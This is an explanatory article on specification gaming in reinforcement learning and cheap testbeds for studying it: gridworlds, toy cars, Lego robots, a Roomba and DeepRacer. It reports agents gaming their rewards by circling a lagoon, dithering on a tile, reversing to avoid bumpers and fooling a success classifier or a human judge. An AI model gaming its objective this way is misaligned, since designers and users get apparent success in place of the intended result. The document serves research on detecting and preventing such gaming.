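# Low-cost driving simulators and small robots as testbeds for specification gaming research

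## What specification gaming is and what a testbed must provide

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system without achieving the outcome its designers intended. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind that drew on about 60 collected examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. Specification gaming is also commonly called reward hacking, and an exploit is a particular behaviour of this kind.

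Driving is well suited to studying specification gaming because good driving is hard to express as a number. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to balance arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws, and that many such factors are hard to measure. But experiments on full-size cars are slow, expensive and dangerous, so researchers produce the behaviour in toy cars, hobby robots, racing games and driving simulators, where a crash does little damage.

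### Reinforcement learning in a toy car

Most of the known cases involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. AWS DeepRacer, a 1/18th-scale racing car from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, is designed to teach this method. According to AWS's *How DeepRacer works*, the user trains the driving software on a virtual track in a simulator and then loads it onto the physical car.

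The software that drives the car is the agent. At each step it receives an image from the front camera (its observation) and responds with a speed and a steering angle (its action). A reward function, usually a short piece of code, then returns a number, the reward. In the scheme AWS describes, the reward is positive while the car stays on the track and negative when it leaves. An episode starts with the car somewhere on the track and ends when the car drives off or completes a lap.

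The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Researchers often discount later rewards, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here, the policy is a neural network. The agent starts by acting randomly, and over many episodes the learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected return.

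The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, and they use it only to judge the agent. Suppose a designer wants fast laps but gives the car one point, without discounting, for every step it spends on the track. A car that completes the lap in 200 steps earns 200 points and one that takes 400 steps earns 400, so training will favour the slower car.

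The learning algorithm has worked correctly in such a case, and Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the specification, which for them includes the training environment as well as the reward. Even the rule that ends an episode can change what the agent learns, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Gymnasium* with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode ends at the finish line and no later rewards count, the agent loses nothing by crashing just beyond it. If the algorithm instead treats the finish as an arbitrary time limit and estimates the rewards that would have followed, the agent has a reason to drive more safely on the last stretch, though this makes its race result somewhat worse.

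### When is a proxy safe?

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the reward function R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

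J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return of one function and lower that of the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. In the toy-car example, points per step and lap time are hackable because switching from the fast policy to the slow one raises the points and lengthens the lap time.

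Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher is never worth less to the owner.

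The paper's main theorem implies that a designer can rarely leave out details as safely as the example might suggest. The theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the current state. Over this set, according to the paper's abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The full theorem also allows the case in which the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Neither case helps a designer much, because a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, and writing a proxy that ranks every policy correctly takes as much knowledge as writing the true reward.

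The proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer safe if the cleaning robot can choose the probability of cleaning each room. Always cleaning the attic and nothing else earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of only 0.9 but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

The general proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. If all stochastic policies are available, small changes to the policy can shift these weights in every direction the environment permits. Unless both returns increase in the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other.

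A slightly wrong weight on passenger comfort is therefore enough to lose the guarantee that a proxy is safe. Considering only policies with nearly optimal proxy return does not restore the guarantee, nor does considering only nearly deterministic policies. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that over a finite set of policies, any reward function is unhackable with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding sets whose visit counts all lie on one line. The cleaning robot had a safe proxy because it had only eight possible plans. The 2022 paper concludes that, in practice, designers who optimize a reward must restrict the available policies or control the optimization.

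The theorem does not predict that an agent will find an exploit. The paper describes hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict. The definition treats both reward functions alike, so it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to discover.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition clearly too restrictive and propose another. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations encountered by a "base policy", such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. Their definition is closer to what an experiment can measure because it supplies a threshold. The 2022 definition is still widely used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate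 Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it to language models.

### What a testbed needs

How often agents find exploits, and how much harm results, are questions for experiment. A testbed is an environment in which researchers can produce a behaviour on purpose, repeat it and measure it. For specification gaming it needs:

- a proxy reward that the researcher can vary
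- a true reward hidden from the agent
- cheap repeated runs
- a way to vary optimization power, which is how widely the agent can search for policies.

Varying the proxy reward while holding the environment fixed lets a researcher trace a behaviour to the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments, including a traffic simulator. They trained agents on each proxy and evaluated them on the true reward, which fell in only five of the nine cases.

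*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was the first suite of test environments with a clearly stated hidden true reward, though Tom Everitt and colleagues had already separated a corrupted reward from a true one in theoretical work. The suite has eight environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which captures what the designers want, including safety. When the two differ, Leike and colleagues call the task a specification problem.

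One of these tasks is a miniature boat race. In another, the agent earns reward for tomato plants that appear watered. It can walk into a bucket that makes every plant look watered while the plants dry out. The performance function counts the plants that are actually wet. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on these two tasks. Both collected high reward but scored poorly on performance, so they would have looked successful to a researcher who plotted only the reward.

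Leike and colleagues deliberately judge an agent by a score it cannot see, called the performance function. They answer the objection that this is unfair by arguing that people want agents to follow the spirit of an objective and that real objectives will contain mistakes. A more serious limitation is that each performance function fits only its own environment, and outside a testbed nobody has written one down.

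The true reward should also be exact and require little computation. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) set out this condition for language models in *Countdown-Code*. Mathematics exercises meet it, but their proxy reward can hardly differ from the true reward. Realistic programming environments allow the two to differ widely, but scoring them takes resource-intensive judgement. Lap time in a simulator meets the condition, but passenger comfort is hard to compute and inexact. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known loopholes in an environment so that a program can check whether the agent used one.

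Experiments need repeated training runs because reinforcement learning gives different results from different random starting points. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because one of the algorithms tended to be unstable. That many runs are practical only if each one costs little.

Pan and colleagues varied optimization power by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. They varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In four of their nine cases, they found a phase transition, in which behaviour changed suddenly and true reward fell sharply. A test with one small agent can therefore miss an exploit that a larger agent would find.

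### Four kinds of platform

The simplest platforms are toy environments that use the Gym interface. OpenAI Gym was released in 2016, and Gymnasium is its maintained successor. The interface has two main commands: "reset" starts an episode, and "step" carries out one action and returns the next observation and the reward. Towers and colleagues describe features that help researchers repeat experiments: many copies of an environment can run side by side, and by convention any change to an environment's behaviour requires a new version number. The library includes a small racing game, Car Racing. In such environments, researchers can measure proxy and true return exactly over very many runs, but they cannot measure the effects of real sensors or real road users, because the environments contain none.

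Traffic and driving simulators add other vehicles. Pan and colleagues used Flow, which extends the traffic simulator SUMO and fills the road with simulated drivers who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A simulator of this kind can measure how an agent's driving affects everyone else, such as the effect on the average commute, but not how people would respond to that driving. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, warn that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about human behaviour in a simulator.

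The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical world that makes a policy behave differently in each. It exists because every simulator approximates effects such as friction and sensor noise, and a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the errors.

That kind of abuse is close to reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues count it as specification gaming, citing a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes the connection by replacing the two reward functions in the 2022 definition with two models of how the world changes. Every conflict between two such models can then be rewritten as a hackable pair of rewards, but a finite set of policies no longer guarantees that a safe approximation exists. A simulator's measure of success can also be wrong, which *Physical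 AI* (2026) calls an objective gap. In its example, the simulator counts a success when a robot inserts a part to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. It recommends checking the simulator's successes against physical outcomes.

Researchers can use a model racing car such as DeepRacer to test whether a policy trained in simulation still gets round a real track. They cannot easily measure the training reward on the physical car, because that reward relies on the simulator to estimate the car's progress and detect when it has left the track. AWS notes that someone also has to put the car back each time it drives off a real track. According to AWS's *Simulated-to-real performance gaps*, the simulated agent takes about ten actions per second, the same rate as the physical car, to narrow the reality gap.

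Hobby robots are the fourth kind. They range from Lego kits to the Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* describes a project in which researchers trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA, evaluated them in a second simulator and then ran them on a physical Duckiebot, to find out how well the second simulator predicted real performance. Researchers can use hobby robots to measure what an agent does when its observations, and sometimes its rewards, come from cheap physical sensors, but the robots cannot repeat a run exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute this partly to the battery. Motor torque depends on voltage, which drops with load and age, so the same command can produce a weaker movement later.

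## Agents that circle for reward: the boat race and the simulated bicycle

One of the best-known cases of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI laboratory OpenAI, describes how a reinforcement learning agent played it.

Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and not directly for moving around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would correlate with finishing the race, so they added the game to an internal benchmark for racing and trained the agent on its score.

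The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

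### Why the exploit needed both the reward and the map

Points for targets would have been a much better proxy on a different map. Circling in the lagoon earned points faster than following the course because the lagoon's three targets were close together and reappeared quickly. If the boat could hit each target only once, the agent would have had to leave the lagoon to earn more than three targets' worth of points. Even with reappearing targets, circling would have earned few points if the targets were far apart. The game's designers could have removed the exploit by moving the targets, without changing the scoring rule.

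The researchers' assumption was probably reasonable for human players. People try to finish the race, so those who score higher may well be racing better. In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, the score could then count as a proxy under the base policy of human play, and its correlation with good racing broke down when an agent optimized the score.

OpenAI's post describes a single agent and gives neither the learning algorithm nor the number of training runs, so it shows that the exploit exists but not how often training leads to it. Much of the other evidence also consists of individual cases. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved. They conclude that the problem persists in models trained on internet-scale data, and that these models' abilities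 can make it worse. Unlike a collection of surprising cases, repeated runs in a testbed can measure how often such behaviour occurs.

### The boat race on a grid

Leike and colleagues rebuilt the CoastRunners problem as one of their gridworlds. The track is a ring of eight cells around a single block of wall. The boat starts in the top left corner. The cell in the middle of each side holds an arrow that points clockwise, and the corners are empty. An episode lasts 100 steps.

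In the source code that Leike and colleagues published, the agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow, a net gain of 2. The hidden performance function adds 1 for each clockwise move and subtracts 1 for each anticlockwise move or bump into a wall.

A lap sailed as intended takes eight moves and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. In 100 steps the boat completes twelve and a half laps and enters 50 arrow tiles, which gives a return of 150 − 100 = 50. The code includes this run as a demonstration of the intended behaviour.

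But the boat can also step from its starting corner onto the first arrow tile, which earns 2 points, and then step back, which loses 1. Repeating this gains 1 point every two moves, so the return over the episode is again 50.

| Behaviour over 100 steps | Return | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise laps | 50 | 100 |
| Back and forth over one arrow tile | 50 | 0 |
| Two bumps into the wall, then clockwise laps | 47 | 96 |

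Discounting does not break the tie, because laps and stepping back and forth both produce the same reward sequence of 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. No other behaviour can earn more than 50, because the arrow tiles are never next to each other and the boat can gain points on every second move at most.

The two functions are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because switching from the clumsy boat in the last row to the one that goes nowhere raises the return from 47 to 50 but lowers the performance from 96 to 0.

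Leike and colleagues report that both their agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to "dither" instead of completing the race. The failure is not limited to one way of learning, since A2C learns from the actions of its current policy, whereas Rainbow also reuses stored experience from earlier policies.

Laps would have earned just as much reward as dithering, so reward alone does not explain why the agents dithered. They probably did so because dithering is easier to learn, though the experiment did not test this. The agent has to learn the right move in only two cells to dither, but in all eight to complete a lap.

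The gridworld is a milder case than CoastRunners, where circling scored more than racing. In the gridworld, an agent that earns the maximum return might still complete every lap, but the reward does not favour laps over stepping back and forth. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid solution, which would require information beyond the reward.

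### The simulated bicycle

Researchers had seen an agent circle for reward 18 years before the CoastRunners post. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action and gives recent actions part of the credit for a reward.

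The goal was 1,000 metres away. An agent that starts by acting at random would almost never reach it, so rewarding only arrival would teach the agent very little. A common solution is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate behaviour so that the agent learns faster. Designers of driving rewards often use reward shaping too.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first experiments. They rewarded the agent for riding the bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

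The faulty reward in CoastRunners was the game's own score, whereas in the bicycle simulation the researchers had added the faulty reward themselves to help the agent learn. There is a general remedy for mistakes in rewards added for this purpose.

Klassen illustrates the mistake with a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions, followed by a goal. Each move between neighbouring positions loses 1 point, and the move from position 4 to the goal earns 100. There is no discounting, so a straight ride from position 1 to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97 points.

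Now suppose the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. The straight ride earns 106 points. But a move from position 1 to position 2 and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat it. After 107 round trips, it has earned more than the straight ride without getting closer to the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

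F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward R. Potential works like height on a hill: the agent gains reward by climbing and has to pay it back when it comes down.

In the example, Klassen gives the four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. Suppose the bicycle rides from position 1 through 2 to 3 and then back through 2 to 1. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the shaping rewards add up to

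(3 − 0) + (6 − 3) + (3 − 6) + (0 − 3) = 0.

The sum is zero around any loop, because each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Only the penalty for the moves remains, so circling loses points again.

| Reward | Straight ride from position 1 | Round trip between positions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | −2 |
| With 3 points for each forward move | 106 | 1 |
| With potential-based shaping | 106 | −2 |

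The factor γ in the formula matters when the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, moving from position 1 to position 2 brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Moving back brings 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which discounting reduces to −2.7, so it cancels the first reward. If the designer left γ out of the formula, the agent would gain 3 and then lose only 2.7, and every round trip would bring a small net gain.

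The same cancellation works along any path, whether or not it returns to its start. For a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total shaping reward depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy from a given state by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. A policy is therefore optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

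Without discounting, the guarantee requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state with a potential of zero. The goal in the bicycle example has a potential of 9, but the designer can make it zero by subtracting 9 from every potential, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. If a time limit cuts an episode short, the potential of the last state stays in the sum. This can give the agent a reason to finish in one place rather than another if the designer doesn't account for it.

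Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to the reward not based on a potential may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. The only exceptions are multiplying the whole reward by a positive number and adding a constant. A one-sided bonus does not lead to circling in every environment, but a designer can trust it only after checking for profitable loops. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping failures to rewards that do not come from a potential.

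The guarantee holds for any potential, even a useless one, so the designer still has to find one that helps. According to Klassen, learning would be easy if each state's potential were the highest return the agent could expect from there. The designer does not know this return in advance but can estimate it. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent crossed a grid, lost 1 point per step, and had each move succeed with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps the agent still needed. In another task, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

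### What shaping cannot repair

The guarantee covers only the added reward F. If the original reward R favours the wrong behaviour, potential-based shaping preserves that preference. Suppose OpenAI had kept the CoastRunners score and added a potential-based reward for progress along the course. The agent might have learned to race sooner, but if circling in the lagoon was the better policy under the score alone, it would still have been better with the shaping reward.

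The gridworld shows the same limit. Leike and colleagues remark that the problem can be understood as the boat's reward not being potential-based. But a potential defined on the eight cells could not reward racing either, because a full lap is also a loop, so its shaping rewards add up to zero. If such a potential replaced the arrow rewards, racing would earn the boat no more than stepping back and forth.

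A designer could instead subtract 3 points whenever the boat backs out of an arrow tile. Stepping back and forth would then lose 2 points every two moves, while full laps would still return 50. This repair works because it changes which policy is best. To write it, the designer has to know that the goal is progress around the track, and cannot learn that from the theorem.

OpenAI suggested three ways to bring in such knowledge, though its post reports no tests of them on CoastRunners. An agent could imitate human players, the vast majority of whom would try to complete the course. People could rate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal is usually to finish the race. But OpenAI warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for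 leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road hardly matters where the stakes are higher.

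## Small robots whose rewards depend on cheap sensors

A designer can fix the grid version of the boat race by penalizing the boat for backing out of an arrow tile, because the program stores the boat's exact position. Small physical robots usually have no such record. Their rewards come from a few inexpensive sensors, and anything the sensors miss cannot affect the reward.

### The Lego robot that went backwards

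In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) examined whether a Lego kit with motors, sensors and a programmable controller was suitable for teaching reinforcement learning. The robot itself ran the learning algorithm, Sarsa, which is a simpler version of the one Randløv and Alstrøm used for their bicycle. Vamplew tried it on two tasks, and the results differed.

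In a path-following task, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the path. Such a reward requires only a sensor that can distinguish the path from the surrounding floor. Mindstorms robots commonly use a downward-facing light sensor for this.

Sarsa keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

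Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the adjustment. The action a′ is the one the robot takes next, even if it is a random move made to explore. Sarsa therefore gives a lower value to places where a random move would reduce the reward, such as a bend in the path.

Vamplew expected the robot to drive forward and follow the bends. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of several dozen cases, it instead learned to drive forward along the first straight, reverse slowly back along it by alternating left and right turns, and repeat the trip.

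The robot had no reverse action, so its backward movement had to come from the turns. Suppose its wheels are 12 cm apart, and it turns left by running its left wheel backwards while the right wheel stands still, and turns right by running its right wheel backwards while the left stands still.

1. A left turn of 10 degrees swings the robot around its right wheel. The left wheel moves back about 2 cm.
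2. A right turn of 10 degrees swings it around its left wheel. The right wheel moves back about 2 cm, and the robot faces its original direction again.
3. The whole robot is now about 2 cm further back and less than 2 mm to one side.

The reward did not depend on the direction of travel. If each step on the path earns 1 point, a robot that follows the whole path perfectly earns the same as one that shuttles along the first straight, as in the gridworld tie. But a robot that is still learning will sometimes miss a bend. If it meets ten bends in 200 steps and loses the path for four steps at five of them, it earns 180 points, while shuttling earns 200. So shuttling probably earned more than trying to follow the whole path.

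A reward for progress around the path would have removed the exploit, but the robot would have needed to measure its position. A light sensor gives much the same reading everywhere on the path. Counting wheel rotations gives a rough estimate of position, but errors accumulate whenever a wheel slips. A reward based purely on position was not feasible with the robot's limited sensors, so Vamplew added a reward for the forward action instead.

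Suppose this bonus is 1 point, so a forward step on the path earns 2 points and a turn earns 1. If a forward step covers 6 cm, the robot needs six turns to return to where it started. Those seven steps earn 8 points, while seven forward steps along the path earn 14. The repair works because the robot always has a record of its own commands, even when it cannot measure their effect.

The size of the bonus matters because the robot also earns it off the path. With a bonus of 3 points, a robot that has to turn on half its steps averages 2.5 points per step on a winding path, but it could earn 3 by driving straight off the path.

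### The Roomba with no rear bumpers

The same list includes the case of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network to teach it to move around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

The only source for this case is a social media post by a hobbyist who goes by Custard Smingleigh. The list gives no video, code or paper for it, so nobody can check the anecdote. The set-up was at least technically possible. *RoombaNet*, a page by another Roomba owner, describes a small Linux computer that rides on the robot and uses the robot's serial interface to drive it and read its sensors. That owner also used the computer to control a Roomba with a neural network. The Lego case has better support, since the list credits Vamplew directly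 as its source.

A simplified version of the Roomba's reward shows the limits of what the bumpers could measure. Suppose that the robot earns 1 point for every 10 cm its wheels travel in either direction and loses 5 points each time something presses a bumper, and that collisions do not slow the wheels.

| Ten seconds of driving | Wheel travel | Collisions | Bumper presses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
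| Forwards, slowly | 200 cm | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Forwards, fast | 300 cm | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Backwards, fast, hitting furniture | 300 cm | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Backwards, fast, over clear floor | 300 cm | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Reversing into furniture earns the same reward as reversing over clear floor because the wheel and bumper readings are the same in both cases. No formula based on these readings alone could distinguish the two. Raising the penalty from 5 points to 500 would make the problem worse, since it would only discourage driving forwards.

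The owner could have rewarded only forward speed, because the wheel commands differ between forward and reverse. That would probably have stopped the Roomba from reversing all the time, but the reward would still not have penalized rear collisions. Penalizing them requires another sensor, such as a rear bumper or a ceiling camera.

The designer of a small robot may know exactly what is wrong with its reward and still be unable to write a better one without changing the hardware. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the game's software already tracked the boats' progress, so the designer could have used that to write a better reward.

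### BricksRL

Twenty years after Vamplew's experiment, Dittert, Moens and De Fabritiis connected Lego robots to modern reinforcement learning software in *BricksRL* (2024). The policy runs on an ordinary computer, which exchanges commands and sensor readings with the robot over Bluetooth up to 11 times per second. They built a two-wheeled robot, a four-legged walker and an arm, and trained them with three standard algorithms (TD3, SAC and DroQ), using five random starting points for each.

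| Task | Where the reward comes from | Training time on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two-wheeler: drive away from a wall | Ultrasonic distance sensor | About 15 minutes |
| Two-wheeler: spin in a given direction | Rotation sensor in the controller | About 10 minutes |
| Walker: walk forwards | Motor angles and commands | About 70 minutes |
| Arm: reach a given pose | Motor angles | 1 to 2 hours |
| Arm: move a ball to a target | Webcam image | 40 minutes to 3 hours |

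Dittert and colleagues were not looking for specification gaming and report none, but some of their rewards differ from the task's stated aim in ways an agent could exploit.

In the first task, the robot has to maximize the distance that the ultrasonic sensor measures. It earns 1 point whenever the measured distance increases and loses 1 whenever it decreases, however large the change. An episode lasts at most 20 steps and ends early if the distance reaches 2,000 mm. A robot that moves away from the wall by 1 cm per step can therefore earn 20 points for moving only 20 cm, while one that reaches 2,000 mm in 12 steps can earn at most 12.

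The results partly fit this incentive. TD3 used the largest movements and got furthest from the wall, but DroQ scored higher on average (8.96 against 7.64) with smaller movements and less distance, although the gap is well within the spread of TD3's scores. TD3 also lost points because its rapid acceleration tilted the robot and made the sensor readings noisy, which sometimes ended an episode abruptly.

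Dittert and colleagues also recorded 100 episodes of a trained SAC agent for a public dataset. The agent averaged 18 points and used nearly all of its 20 steps, so it rarely reached the maximum distance early. The reward favours this, but a robot that drove at a steady, moderate speed and arrived near the end of the episode would produce the same figures. Settling the matter would require using the final distance as the true reward.

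In this task, a single command drives both wheels equally, so the robot can only move forwards or backwards. This rules out one obvious exploit. A robot that could turn might point its sensor at an open part of the room and register a large distance without going anywhere. The single command is a practical example of restricting the available policies, as Skalse and colleagues recommend.

The walker's reward does not measure walking at all. Let d(x, y) be the angle between the positions of two leg motors, from 0 to 180 degrees. Writing LF for the left front leg, RB for the right back leg and so on, the main part of the reward is

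−[d(LF, RB) + d(RF, LB) + (180 − d(LF, RF)) + (180 − d(LB, RB))] / 180.

The reward peaks at zero when diagonally opposite legs move together and the left and right legs of each pair are half a turn apart. A walking robot whose feet slip on a polished floor can score as high as one that crosses the room.

Standing still in the right pose would also bring this part of the reward to zero. Whether standing or moving earns more then depends on a smaller term computed from the motor commands. The printed formula slightly favours movement, because it subtracts the sum of the commands, and the commands that turn the legs fastest have the lowest values. The paper, however, describes the term as a penalty for large actions, which would favour standing still.

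All three algorithms produced a forward gait on the real robot. The designers had, in effect, put a workable gait into the reward, and the motors could turn in only one direction. Dittert and colleagues also trained the walker in a simulation that models only four motor angles, which change with each command, plus some noise. The simulation has no floor or body. Policies trained in it worked on the real robot almost as well as policies trained on the robot itself, which was possible because the reward never depended on the floor.

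The gap is much smaller for the arm's first task, because the goal is a set of motor angles and the motors contain rotation sensors. In the ball task, a program finds the red ball in the webcam image and penalizes its distance from the target. If the program cannot find the ball, it repeats the previous reward. If an arm brought the ball close to the target and then hid it from the camera, it would keep receiving the same small penalty wherever the ball went next. Dittert and colleagues do not report that any agent did this.

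### Rewards from a screen, a classifier or a person

Several newer platforms for learning on physical robots avoid some of these limits by taking the reward from elsewhere. For *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that works the controller of an Atari games console. The game runs in an emulator, and a camera faces a screen that shows both the picture and the reward. Because the reward comes from the game software, the robot does not have to measure its own success with a cheap sensor. The system learned continuously for weeks without a mechanical failure.

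A physical joystick would not fix faults in the game's scoring, however. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent that played the Atari game Elevator Action by staying on the first floor and killing the first enemy over and over for a small reward. Javed and colleagues report a different problem, that even small changes in conditions between learning and deployment can make a policy perform much worse.

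*The Open Ant* (2026) presents a physical robot modelled on the Ant, a popular simulated robot in the Gymnasium library. The robot can learn directly on the hardware or use a policy trained in the accompanying simulation. If the physical robot can measure the same reward as the simulated one, a researcher could give both the same task and test whether an exploit appears in both.

*LeRobot* (2026) describes an open-source library that supports several low-cost robot arms. The library includes HIL-SERL, a method in which a person can take over the robot during training to correct it. *HIL-SERL* (2024) reports near-perfect success on almost all of its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training. In Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide*, the user first gives a small set of demonstrations, which the software uses to train a reward classifier, a neural network that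 judges whether the task has succeeded.

A classifier can reward outcomes that bumpers and distance sensors cannot detect, but an agent can exploit its mistakes too. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved in a way that the classifier's training examples did not cover, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker.

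A person can also supply the reward. In *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, a hobbyist describes training a small arm in 2026 by pressing a key to signal whether it had succeeded. None of these newer projects presents specification gaming among its main findings. A human judge would easily notice a flipped Lego block, but still needs a clear view. In another case on the list, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object, and the person judging the video thought the hand had grasped the object.

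## Model racing cars: AWS DeepRacer and RoboRacer

AWS DeepRacer users can base the reward on the car's exact position, which the training simulator always has, whereas a Roomba's owner has to build the reward from whatever the robot can sense. Unwanted behaviour in DeepRacer is therefore rarely due to a missing sensor, and the user has to look at the reward function.

### From the simulator to the carpet

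*DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at AWS. The car's camera delivers 15 images per second, which the software shrinks to 160 by 120 pixels and converts to greyscale. For each image, the policy network outputs one of ten actions, which combine two throttle levels with five steering angles. The car can only move forwards, so it cannot game its reward by reversing, as the Lego robot and the Roomba did.

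The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent updates its policy after every 20 episodes. Each episode starts at one of the waypoints, which are points along the middle of the track. The car counts as off the track once it is more than half the track's width from the middle line.

The user writes the reward as a Python function. According to AWS's *Create a model*, the simulator passes it 23 variables at each step, including the car's position, speed and steering angle and the percentage of the lap completed. Balaji and colleagues rewarded the car for staying near the center line, because at the edge a small error takes it off the track and the camera loses sight of the road.

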